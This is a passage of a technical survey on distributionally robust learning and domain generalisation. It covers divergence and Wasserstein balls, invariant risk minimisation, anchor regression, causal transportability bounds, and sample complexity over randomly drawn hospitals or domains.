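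There is also no general rule for choosing the radius. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of $f$ and $\rho$ an important open question. They suggest splitting the training data into deliberately different parts, for example by outcome, and choosing the values that work well across them. This assumes that the differences within the training data resemble the difference between the training data and the target.

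### How many records robustness takes

With finite samples, the centre of the ball is itself an estimate. The available guarantees cover a range of divergences, the Cressie–Read family:

$$f_s(t)=\frac{t^s-st+s-1}{s(s-1)},\qquad s>1 .$$

The case $s=2$ is half the chi-squared divergence. A smaller $s$ lets the adversary put very large weights on a few records, and a sample says little about such rare cases. For bounded losses and classes that are not too rich, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the gap between the trained predictor's worst-case risk and the best possible one shrinks at the rate

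$$n^{-1/\max(2,\,s_*)},\qquad s_*=\frac{s}{s-1},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can have a faster rate in general. For the chi-squared ball, halving the gap takes four times as many records, as in ordinary learning. For $s=1.5$, it takes eight times as many.

Their proof replaces the class with a finite list of predictors, chosen so that each predictor in the class has nearly the same loss as one on the list *for every possible patient*. Some very simple classes have no such list. For example, rules that flag an interval of lactate levels have a VC dimension of only 2, but any two different rules disagree completely about some reading, so no finite list is enough. Zhou and Liu instead use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Their bound can cover such cases, but it shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/(2s_*)}$. For a chi-squared ball,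 halving the bound would take 16 times as many records.

For classification error, the slower rate is unnecessary. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) uses the fact that worst-case error depends only on ordinary error. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and a fixed chi-squared radius, it finds that about $d/\varepsilon^2$ records are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case error. If some rule is perfect on the training distribution, the number needed is still of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$, compared with $d/\varepsilon$ for ordinary learning.

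Robustness takes more data because the worst-case error rises sharply as the ordinary error moves away from zero. With a ball of size 0.5, a worst-case error of 1% requires an ordinary error of about 0.02%, which takes roughly 50 times as many records as an ordinary error of 1%. Pooled training achieves both rates up to logarithmic factors, so in this setting a hospital that wants robustness needs more data but not a new algorithm.

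### Moving patients

If the target hospital's laboratory uses different chemicals, it may report every lactate level 0.2 higher than the training hospitals would. If none of the target's readings then appear in the training data, the target lies outside every f-divergence ball. A *Wasserstein distance* between the two populations can still be small. It is the lowest average cost of turning one population into the other, where $c(z,z_0)$ is the cost of changing patient $z_0$ into patient $z$. If the cost is the squared change in the reading, the laboratory shift gives a distance of only 0.04.

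Researchers often set the transport cost to infinity when the outcome changes. Using the Wasserstein ball then means assuming that outcomes stay the same when measurements change slightly, which covariate shift does not imply. In the impossibility example with odd and even last digits, the target where everyone survives is very close to the source in Wasserstein distance, but the target where everyone dies is infinitely far away.

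The worst case over the ball again has a simpler form. For any charge $\gamma\ge0$ per unit of cost, let

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\max_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\},$$

which is the most that the adversary can gain by moving patient $z_0$. It follows that $\ell(z)\le\phi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$ for every possible move. Averaging this over the cheapest way to turn $P$ into $Q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\rho\qquad\text{for every }Q\text{ in the ball.}$$

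Under mild conditions, the best choice of $\gamma$ makes the right-hand side equal to the worst-case risk.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turn this into an algorithm. They fix $\gamma$ instead of the radius and repeat three steps:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Change its input by gradient ascent on the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost.
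3. Update the model to reduce its loss on the changed example.

This is a form of *adversarial training*, which developers use to protect neural networks against *adversarial examples*, inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a network misclassify them. The usual version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|u\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+u,y)\Big].$$

The Wasserstein ball gives exactly this objective if the transport cost is zero up to distance $\epsilon$ and infinite beyond it. The adversary then moves each input to the worst point within $\epsilon$, whatever the value of $\gamma$. With a squared-distance cost, the limit applies to the average squared distance instead, so the adversary can move a few inputs far and leave the others unchanged.

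Step 2 is reliable only if the loss is smooth in the input and $\gamma$ is large enough to make the problem concave. For ReLU networks, which are not smooth, finding the worst change is NP-hard. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small ball, so the guarantees of Sinha and colleagues cover small to moderate shifts. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training in their implementation, but the inequality above gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for any radius.

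The ranking theorem of Hu and colleagues does not hold for Wasserstein balls, because the worst-case error now also depends on how close correctly classified patients are to the decision threshold. Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 5% of patients. Under the first, another 10% of patients are 0.1 units from the threshold and the rest are much farther away. Moving that 10% across the threshold gives a mean squared distance of $0.10\times0.1^2=0.001$ over all patients, so the worst-case error in a ball of radius 0.001 is about 15%. Under the second, every correctly classified patient is at least one unit from the threshold, so the worst-case error in the same ball is at most 5.1%.

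### From small perturbations to unseen domains

Domain generalisation usually involves larger changes than these. A photograph and a sketch of a dog differ in most of their pixels, so a ball around photographs wide enough to include the sketch may also include pictures of other things. Domain generalisation methods therefore restrict the ball.

One way to choose the ball's centre and size is to use several sources. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge*, build a separate ball for each class. Its centre is a kind of average of the sources' distributions for that class, and its radius is the largest distance from the centre to any source. On one collection of photographs with five classes, these balls were so large that every pair overlapped. The worst-case distributions for birds and cars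 could then have been indistinguishable, so the method also keeps the worst-case distributions of different classes a minimum distance apart.

With fewer than ten training images per class in each source, they reported average accuracies at least 3.75% higher than the other methods' on each of three image collections. But their method uses unlabelled target images when it makes predictions, which domain generalisation does not allow. On the collection of photographs, with five images per class, this step alone raised accuracy from 45.0% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 10%. Much of the reported advantage may therefore come from access to the target. Their bound on the target error contains the familiar joint error $\lambda$, here for the centre and the target.

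A second approach restricts the directions in which the adversary can move an image. *Moderately Distributional Exploration for Domain Generalization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an image combines content, which determines the label, with style, which does not, and lets the adversary change only the style. One version uses a Fourier transform to split each image into phase and amplitude, treating phase as content and amplitude as style. It keeps the phase, blends the amplitude with those of other training images, and searches for the blend with the highest loss. A second version blends statistics of a neural network's internal features instead. Training uses both the original and the altered images.

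Their bound on the target risk includes the distance from the target's style to the nearest style in the family. Allowing more styles can reduce this distance to zero, but it also raises the lowest risk training can reach. Their experiments showed the same trade-off, and the altered images lost their content when the range of styles was too wide.

| Accuracy on the unseen domain | Pooled training | Best earlier method | Style exploration |
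|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 79.9% | 86.0% | 86.9% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 64.7% | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| Digits-DG (four sets of digits) | 73.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% |

These are averages over the choice of unseen domain. The gain over pooled training was largest for sketches in PACS, where accuracy rose from 69.5% to 85.8%. The gains over the best earlier methods were much smaller, between 0.3 and 1.4 percentage points. Dai and colleagues also report that results depend heavily on how the method separates style from content. The styles it explores are blends of styles in the training images, so it still relies on the mixture assumption, but for style instead of whole domains. The theory also assumes that content has the same distribution and the same relation to the label in every domain, including the target.

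## If the target shares a mechanism or a symmetry with the sources

Every guarantee for mixtures or balls weakens as the target moves away from the training data. A learner can sometimes predict much farther away if it uses something that stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most of its training photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so the classifier learns to recognise the landscape and fails on cows on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass, and 90% in another's. The difference suggests that the landscape is an unreliable clue, while the shape of a cow is the same in both countries. A classifier that uses only shape should also work where no cow stands on grass, even though any mixture of the two countries has between 80%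 and 90% of its cows on grass.

The usual assumption, according to Jalaldoust (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, is causal: the mechanism that generates the label stays the same, while the mechanisms that generate the inputs may change. A *mechanism* is the rule by which a variable gets its value from its causes and some noise, and an *intervention* replaces one such rule with another. One can also assume a symmetry, for example that rotating a photograph does not change which animal it shows. Either way, the learner still has a target family and a worst-case problem:

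| Approach | Target family |
|---|---|
| Prediction from causes | Everything that interventions on variables other than the outcome can produce |
| Anchor regression | Shifts up to a chosen size, in directions in which the sources differ |
| Invariant risk minimisation | All domains in which some learned features have the same relation to the outcome |
| Risk extrapolation | Combinations of the sources in which some weights are negative |
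| Known transformations | The training distribution after any transformation on a list |
| Partial transportability | All targets compatible with a causal graph and the source data |

### Predicting from causes alone

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small linear model to show why causes are special. Suppose that $X_1$ is the severity of an infection, $Y$ is the organ damage it causes, and $X_2$ is the amount of treatment that doctors give in response:

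$$X_1\leftarrow N_1,\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N_2 .$$

The noise terms are independent with mean zero. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 at one source hospital and 20 at the other, and $N_2$ has variance 1. The best linear prediction of the damage from both inputs is

$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2 .$$

At the first hospital the coefficients are 0.09 and 0.91, and the mean squared error is 0.91. The prediction $\hat Y=X_1$, which uses only the cause, has a mean squared error of 10 there.

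Now suppose that doctors at the target hospital decide on treatment in some other way. The error of the causal predictor is $Y-X_1=N_Y$, which contains neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$, so its risk stays at 10 whatever happens to infections or treatment. Any other linear predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ can have an arbitrarily large error. If $b\neq0$, an intervention can set $X_2$ to a huge value. If $b=0$ and $a\neq1$, it can do the same to $X_1$. The causal predictor is therefore the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk over all interventions that leave the mechanism of $Y$ alone. (Arjovsky and colleagues also let the variance of $N_Y$ change within a finite range, and the top of that range is then the worst-case risk.)

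Training for the worst mixture of the two hospitals would not produce this predictor, because the best coefficient on $X_2$ is between 0.91 and 0.95 in every mixture.

But the causal predictor's error at the first hospital is eleven times as large as it needs to be. If the target hospital gives every patient $t$ more units of treatment, the mean squared error of the two-input predictor is $0.91+0.83t^2$, so the causal predictor is better only if $t$ is above about 3.3.

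### Shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, protect against shifts up to a chosen size instead of arbitrary interventions. Their method needs an *anchor* $A$, a variable that may affect the others but that none of them affects, such as which hospital a record comes from. If $r=Y-b^\top X$ is the error of a linear predictor, anchor regression minimises

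$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r\mid A])^2\big].$$

When the anchor is the hospital, the first term measures how much errors vary within hospitals, and the second is the squared average error at each hospital. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors common to a whole hospital.

For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor already moves the data, and their squared size is at most $\gamma$ times that of the shifts in the training data.

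Their main example has a hidden variable. In hospital terms, let $X$ be the dose of a drug, $Y$ the organ damage and $H$ the severity of the illness, which nobody records:

$$X\leftarrow A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y\leftarrow X+2H+\varepsilon_Y .$$

The anchor is $+1$ at one hospital and $-1$ at the other, with equal numbers of patients, and $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. If the target hospital shifts the dose by $t$ instead, the predictor $bX$ has a mean squared error of

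$$(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1+t^2(1-b)^2 .$$

Setting $t^2=\gamma$ and minimising gives $b=(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$.

| Method | $b$ | Error at the sources ($t=\pm1$) | $t=2.2$ | $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Causal effect ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ beats the causal effect until $t$ reaches about 3.5. As with the radius of a ball, someone has to choose $\gamma$ without seeing the target.

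The direction of the shift also matters. If the target's patients are $t$ units more severely ill, the error of each predictor rises by $(3-b)^2t^2$. That is $4t^2$ for the causal effect and $1.8t^2$ for least squares, so the causal effect is worse at every $t$. The guarantee does not cover this case because the source hospitals differ only in the dose. If they also differed in severity, the family would include shifts in severity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow the anchor to affect hidden variables and even the outcome, but it may then be impossible to recover the causal effect from the data.

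### Learning which features are invariant

In photographs, no single pixel is a cause of anything, so the learner first has to find features whose relation to the label is stable. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns a representation $\Phi(x)$ and a predictor $w$ on top of it. It minimises the total source risk, but $w$ must be the best predictor for every source at once:

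$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_i R_{P_i}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_{P_i}(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every source } i .$$

In the infection example, a representation that keeps only $X_1$ meets the constraint, because the best coefficient on $X_1$ is 1 at both hospitals, but one that keeps both inputs does not. Since the constraint is hard to enforce, the practical version fixes $w=1$ and adds a penalty whenever rescaling the model's output would lower the loss on some source.

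Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear representations, invariance across sufficiently varied sources implies invariance across the whole family. With $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, about $d-r+d/r$ sources are enough, which is 52 for $d=100$ and $r=50$. In their experiments, two were often enough. They have no such theorem for nonlinear representations.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which each example has some stable features, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and $d_e$ unstable ones. Even with unlimited data from each source, the linear version of IRM finds the best predictor based on stable features only if there are more than $d_e$ sources. A case with two sources and two unstable features shows what goes wrong. Suppose that patients who later die average this far above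 the midpoint on each feature, that survivors average equally far below it, and that the noise is the same everywhere:

| | Length of notes | Number of tests | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second source | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Target | −1 | −3 | −4 |

Neither feature has a stable relation to death, but their sum has the same relation at both sources. IRM therefore permits a predictor that uses the sum, and selects it because it lowers the risk at both hospitals. At the target, the sum predicts in the wrong direction. A third source with averages of 2 and 3 would reveal the problem, since no weighted sum of the two features has the same relation to death at all three. With photographs, adding sources may not be enough, because there can be far more unstable features than available sources.

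For nonlinear representations, more sources may not help unless they nearly cover the range of possible domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the data of each source and behaves like the pooled predictor everywhere else. With 100 unstable features, it can differ from the truly invariant predictor on fewer than four in a million training examples, so the difference barely affects the IRM penalty. On a target far enough from every source, it behaves like the pooled predictor on nearly all examples. If the unstable correlations are also strongly reversed there, the error can exceed 97%.

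This proves that such a predictor exists, though training might not find it. But Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that its lower loss on the few remaining examples will often make it the preferred solution. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that, even in very simple cases, the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances and generalise worse than pooled training. Sampling error adds to the problem.

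### Mixtures with negative weights

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from mixtures of the sources and let the weights fall below zero. The weights still add up to 1, and none may be below a limit $\lambda_{\min}$. The worst-case risk over $k$ sources is then

$$(1-k\lambda_{\min})\max_iR_{P_i}(h)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_iR_{P_i}(h),$$

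which puts the lowest allowed weight on every source except the worst. With $\lambda_{\min}=0$ it is the largest source risk.

The standard test for these methods, from Arjovsky and colleagues, shows why negative weights might be useful. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when a quarter of the labels are wrong and every image is red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images from the first source, 90% from the second and 10% from the target. Since

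$$8\times80\%-7\times90\%=10\%,$$

the target is exactly the combination with weights 8 and −7, and every predictor's target risk is $8R_{P_1}-7R_{P_2}$. A rule that uses only colour has source errors of 20% and 10%, so its target error is $8\times20\%-7\times10\%=90\%$. A perfect reader of shapes errs on 25% everywhere, and the formula also gives 25%. Training for the worst ordinary mixture would prefer colour, because 20% is less than 25%. With $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, the learner prefers shape.

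In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, pooled training reached 17% accuracy on this target, and training for the worst mixture reached 22%. IRM reached 67%, and a simpler form of risk extrapolation, which penalises the variance of the source risks, reached 69%. The best possible accuracy is 75%. Some of these results relied on settings tuned on the target. In a comparison that tuned settings on source data, IRM, risk extrapolation and pooled training all scored about 52%.

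Negative weights can also describe targets that cannot exist. If 10% of the first hospital's patients and 50% of the second's are children, weights of 8 and −7 give a target where −270% of patients are children. Protecting against such a target can make the learner too cautious.

Demanding equal risks is also a mistake when some hospitals' outcomes are noisier than others'. In the infection example, the causal predictor has a risk of 10 at one hospital and 20 at the other, so a strict version of risk extrapolation would reject it. Krueger and colleagues report that their method did poorly on tasks of this kind, while IRM did well. They also prove that equal risks identify the causal predictor in a linear model if the domains include three interventions on each input that fix it at different values, which amounts to 300 domains for 100 inputs.

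### Known transformations

Suppose the target hospital's laboratory reports concentrations in different units, so that every reading is multiplied by the same unknown factor. The readings may be far from anything in the training data, but the change does not affect the patients' outcomes or the output of any rule that depends only on which of two readings is higher.

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, give the learner one training distribution $P$ and a set $\mathcal T$ of transformations that leave labels unchanged. The objective is

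$$\min_{h\in H}\ \max_{T\in\mathcal T}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[h(T(x))\neq y\big].$$

Let $H\circ\mathcal T$ be the class of all rules that first apply some $T$ and then some $h$. A learner that minimises the worst error over transformed copies of its records gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case error in $H$ with about

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H\circ\mathcal T)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

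records, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

For neural networks, linear transformations such as a change of units or the rotation of an image do not increase the VC dimension. The first layer applies a linear map, and a linear transformation followed by a linear map is another linear map, so $H\circ\mathcal T$ contains no rules that were not already in $H$. However, Montasser and colleagues construct other classes, of VC dimension 1, for which $\mathrm{VC}(H\circ\mathcal T)$ is arbitrarily large. Any learner that must return a rule from $H$ then needs on the order of $\mathrm{VC}(H\circ\mathcal T)$ records.

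If $\mathcal T$ contains $k$ transformations, the VC dimension of $H\circ\mathcal T$ is at most of order $d+\log k$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$. With $d=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a million transformations, the learner needs about 12,000 records, ignoring constants. Learning a million unrelated distributions would take about 100 million. Transformations require fewer records because the learner can make a million versions of each record instead of collecting a new one from every distribution.

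*Data augmentation*, a common practice, adds the transformed copies to the training data. This is enough to minimise the largest error over transformations if some rule in $H$ is perfect under every transformation. Otherwise, augmentation minimises the average error, and the learner has to play the game with changing weights to minimise the largest one.

A learner that knows little about the transformations might put many candidates on the list, but this can ruin the worst-case objective. Montasser and colleagues give this example:

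| | First transformation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Rule 2 | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| Rule 3 | 49% | 49% | 49% |

All three rules have a worst error of 49%, so the learner may return the third. Their alternative is to choose the rule with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on as many transformations as possible, which is the first rule here. If some rule in $H$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon/3$ on $k$ transformations, then with enough records the chosen rule has an error of at most $3\varepsilon$ on at least $k$ transformations. The learner can check which transformations these are, but this does not show whether the target's transformation is among them.

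Developers can also learn the transformations. In *model-based domain generalisation*, they train a generative model on the sources to turn an image from one domain into a similar image from another, and then train a predictor whose output does not change under these transformations. The learned transformations can reflect only the differences among the sources. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, having all the transformations that preserve the label is equivalent to having sufficiently diverse training domains, and calls this impractical in general.

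### Bounding the target risk with a causal graph

Researchers may know which mechanisms can change without knowing how. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use such knowledge to bound a predictor's target risk. In one of their examples, ten yes-or-no causes and a hidden factor determine the outcome $Y$. A variable $W$ usually reveals the hidden factor, and a variable $Z$ copies $Y$ 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise. The distribution of the causes and the mechanism of $W$ may change, while the mechanisms of $Y$ and $Z$ may not. They report these errors for one possible target:

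| Rule based on | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The third rule does best at the target, even though $Z$ is an effect of $Y$, because $Z$ differs from $Y$ at most 10% of the time however the causes and $W$ change. Prediction from causes is the safest choice if every other mechanism may change, but here the graph rules out many of those changes.

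The general method searches for the worst target that the assumptions allow. A *selection diagram* shows which variables affect which, and marks the mechanisms that may differ between each source and the target. If all variables are discrete, each mechanism is a random choice from a finite list of functions. For a yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause, the list has four entries: always yes, always no, copy the cause, and reverse it. The computer then looks for the probabilities of these functions that maximise the predictor's target risk, under two constraints:

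1. The model must reproduce the distribution of every source.
2. Unmarked mechanisms must be the same at the source and the target.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the maximum is the smallest valid upper bound on the risk across all compatible targets. For larger problems, they replace the lists of functions with neural networks. To train a predictor, they repeatedly generate data from the worst target found so far and retrain the predictor to do well on all the targets generated up to that point.

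With the coloured digits, their search found targets on which the pooled predictor had an error of 95%, group DRO 90% and IRM 65%. Their method reached 25%, the best possible, but it was the only method given the graph, which marks colour as unreliable.

These numbers are the worst cases the search found, and an incomplete search makes a predictor look safer than it is. In the example with $Z$, the search found worst errors of 90% for the first rule and 5% for the third, but the equations allow targets with errors of 100% and 10%, for instance if $W$ is always the opposite of the hidden factor and all ten causes are absent.

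### Which assumptions the source records can refute

With enough records from the sources, we can refute the claim that a given set of features is invariant. In the infection example, the best coefficient on treatment is 0.91 at one hospital and 0.95 at the other, so the two inputs together have no stable relation to organ damage. This test works only because the hospitals differ. If $\sigma^2$ were 10 at both, the coefficients would match and treatment would pass.

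A relation can pass the test at every source and still fail at the target. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give a skin cancer example in which one symptom may or may not have the same relation to the disease in the target population. A model should use the symptom along with the causes of the disease if the relation is the same, but using it may do harm if the relation differs. The source records are the same in both cases, as in the two-target argument. They give this uncertainty as one of two reasons pooled training often beats invariance methods in practice. The other is that invariant features may predict poorly. More sources can make this second problem worse because each additional domain shrinks the set of features that are invariant across all of them, as *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances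 for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues.

The sources also provide no information about shifts in directions in which they do not differ. Suppose that doctors at both source hospitals prescribe a second drug in the same way, giving more of it to sicker patients. The drug's effect cannot be separated from the effect of severity in the records, so many models fit them, each with a different worst-case risk if the target prescribes the drug differently. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, propose minimising the largest of these worst-case risks. They prove for a linear setting that existing robust methods are suboptimal in such cases. On gene expression data, those methods fell further behind the proposed one as more of the test data came from unseen kinds of environment.

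Source data can likewise refute only some of the assumptions in a causal graph. If no set of mechanisms satisfies both constraints in the search for the worst target, the graph or its markings must be wrong. But the 10% bound for the rule based on $Z$ depends on $Z$ working the same way at the target, which source data cannot refute. For a symmetry, records of the same patients in both units would show whether a rule's predictions change with the units. If every source uses the same units, someone who knows the laboratory has to supply the claim that the target's readings differ only by a constant factor.

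## If the domains are drawn at random from one population

One can assume that the source and target hospitals are drawn independently at random from all the hospitals in a country, instead of assuming how the target resembles the sources. A new hospital then relates to the source hospitals as a new patient relates to the patients in a training set, so the usual theory of learning from samples applies with hospitals in place of patients.

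Suppose a predictor has an error above 30% at 5% of the country's hospitals. If researchers test it at 60 random hospitals, the chance that they miss all the bad ones is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. Low error at all 60 is therefore good evidence that few hospitals are bad, even if hospitals differ in arbitrary ways. This calculation assumes a single predictor chosen in advance. A learner that picks its predictor from a class after seeing the data may need more hospitals.

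### Predictors that also see the target's inputs

The idea of a probability distribution over learning problems goes back to Jonathan Baxter (2000). Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, applied it to blood tests. A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical properties of each cell in a blood sample, and a pathologist marks which cells are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell that matters for diagnosing leukaemia. Each patient is a domain and each cell is an example. A new patient's sample contains tens of thousands of unlabelled cells, and pathologists draw the boundary between lymphocytes and other cells by looking at plots of the whole sample.

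Blanchard and colleagues therefore give the predictor two inputs, the cell $x$ and the distribution $Q_X$ of all the patient's cells. Their training method multiplies the similarity between two cells by the similarity between the two patients' samples, so a labelled cell has most influence on predictions for similar cells from similar patients. If all patients counted as equally alike, the method would reduce to pooled training.

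Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, prove that for $n$ random source domains, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor of limited complexity satisfies

$$\big|\text{average source loss}-\text{expected loss on a new domain}\big|\;\le\;C\,\frac{2+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $C$ depends on the loss and the similarity measures. Halving the bound takes four times as many patients, and more cells per patient do not reduce it.

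As $n$ grows, the method's average risk approaches the lowest that any predictor with these two inputs can have. That minimum depends on how much the inputs reveal about the labelling rule. If a hospital reports lactate in units that make every reading nine times as large, the predictor can detect this from the readings and use a threshold nine times as high. But the two possible children's hospitals in the impossibility proof have identical inputs and different labelling rules, so seeing the inputs does not help. If the inputs never reveal anything about the rule, the method does no better than pooled training.

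In an earlier version of the same paper, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) use artificial data to show an extreme case in which their method helps. The points in each domain fill an ellipse with a random tilt, and a point's label depends on which side of the long axis it lies. Pooled training did no better than guessing, however much data it had, while the error of their method fell as they added domains and examples. They also report clear gains over pooling on voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease and on simulated satellite signals. On the blood samples in the 2011 paper, with ten patients for training and 25 for testing, the error was 2.29%, compared with 2.32% for pooling, a difference of three cells in 10,000. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that existing work had not settled when the approach helps or how to detect that it has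 failed.

The method never trains on the target, but it needs a batch of target inputs before it can predict anything, which most later work on domain generalisation does not allow.

### Average error over domains

Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, also aim for low average error, but their predictor takes only the example itself as input. The average error over random domains is the expected error on a random example from a random domain. A learner can therefore keep one patient from each source hospital and discard the rest. These patients are independent draws from a single distribution, so ordinary learning theory applies. For a VC dimension of 100 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner needs about 10,000 hospitals, ignoring constants.

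Garg and colleagues ask when more records per domain can reduce the number of domains needed. In one of their models, some features predict the label equally well in every domain, and each of the others, the unreliable ones, is only weakly correlated with the label in at least 10% of domains. The learner keeps a feature only if its correlation is strong in every source domain. It keeps a given unreliable feature after $n$ source domains with probability at most $0.9^n$, so the number of domains needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of features.

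They tested a softer version of this rule on telling faculty pages from student pages, using web pages from four computer science departments. On pages from 100 other universities, it generally did better than a standard way of selecting words. One of the words it flagged as unreliable was "19", which appeared in some universities' student pages because they had been downloaded at 7 p.m. and the file included the download time. However, the theory requires many more than four sources. By the calculation above, with 547 words, it takes about 90 universities to be 95% sure that no unreliable word is kept.

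A low average error limits the share of bad domains. If the average is 3%, at most 10% of hospitals can have an error above 30%, because a larger share would push the average over 3% even if all the others had zero error. But if the average is 25%, up to 83% of hospitals could have an error above 30%.

### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao ask for low error on nearly every domain instead. If $\mathcal M$ is the distribution from which the domains come, the goal is a predictor $h$ with

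$$\Pr_{Q\sim\mathcal M}\big[R_Q(h)\le\tau\big]\;\ge\;1-\gamma .$$

With $\tau=30\%$ and $\gamma=5\%$, the error may exceed 30% at no more than 5% of hospitals. $H$ is assumed to contain a universal predictor whose error is at most $\tau-\alpha$ at every hospital, for some margin $\alpha$. Nothing is assumed about how the hospitals are related.

The number of hospitals the learner needs depends on how freely a predictor's success can vary across hospitals. A set of domains is *shattered* if, however it is split into two groups, some predictor in $H$ has error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in the first group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. The *domain shattering dimension* $D$ is the size of the largest shattered set.

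If $\tau=30\%$ and $\alpha=10$ percentage points, an error below 20% is good and one above 30% is bad. Two hospitals are shattered if $H$ contains rules with all four combinations of good and bad errors at the two hospitals. Even lactate thresholds can shatter two hospitals. At hospital A, 40% of patients have a lactate level of 4 and die. At hospital B, 18% have a level of 2 and die, and another 18% have a level of 6 and survive, perhaps because doctors treat them more aggressively. The four rules below are right about everyone else.

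| Predict death above | Error at A | Error at B | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% | Good at both |
| 3 | 0% | 36% | Good only at A |
| 5 | 40% | 36% | Bad at both |
| 7 | 40% | 18% | Good only at B |

Good results at A therefore provide no evidence about results at B. Shattering three hospitals requires eight rules, one for each combination of low and high error. Lactate thresholds can provide all eight if the error at the third hospital switches between 16% and 32% four times as the threshold rises.

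If every rule that is good at one hospital has an error of at most 30% at the others, no two hospitals are shattered and $D$ is at most 1. If every rule in $H$ has an error of at most 30% everywhere, $D$ is 0 and the learner needs no data. The fat-shattering dimension, an older measure, can be large in this second case because it allows a different threshold for each domain.

### Min-max training on sampled domains

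The algorithm estimates every predictor's error at each sampled hospital to within $\varepsilon$. It then picks the predictor whose largest estimated error is smallest. This is the same objective as for mixtures of the sources, but random sampling extends the guarantee to hospitals that are not mixtures of the sampled ones. If the universal predictor's error is at most $\tau-\alpha-2\varepsilon$ everywhere, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of hospitals where the chosen predictor's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

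$$\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for $n$ sampled hospitals. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a dimension of 3 and a bad share of 5% require 60 hospitals. Halving the bad share takes about twice as many hospitals, because some predictor is good at all of them. This is the counterpart of ordinary learning when some rule is perfect.

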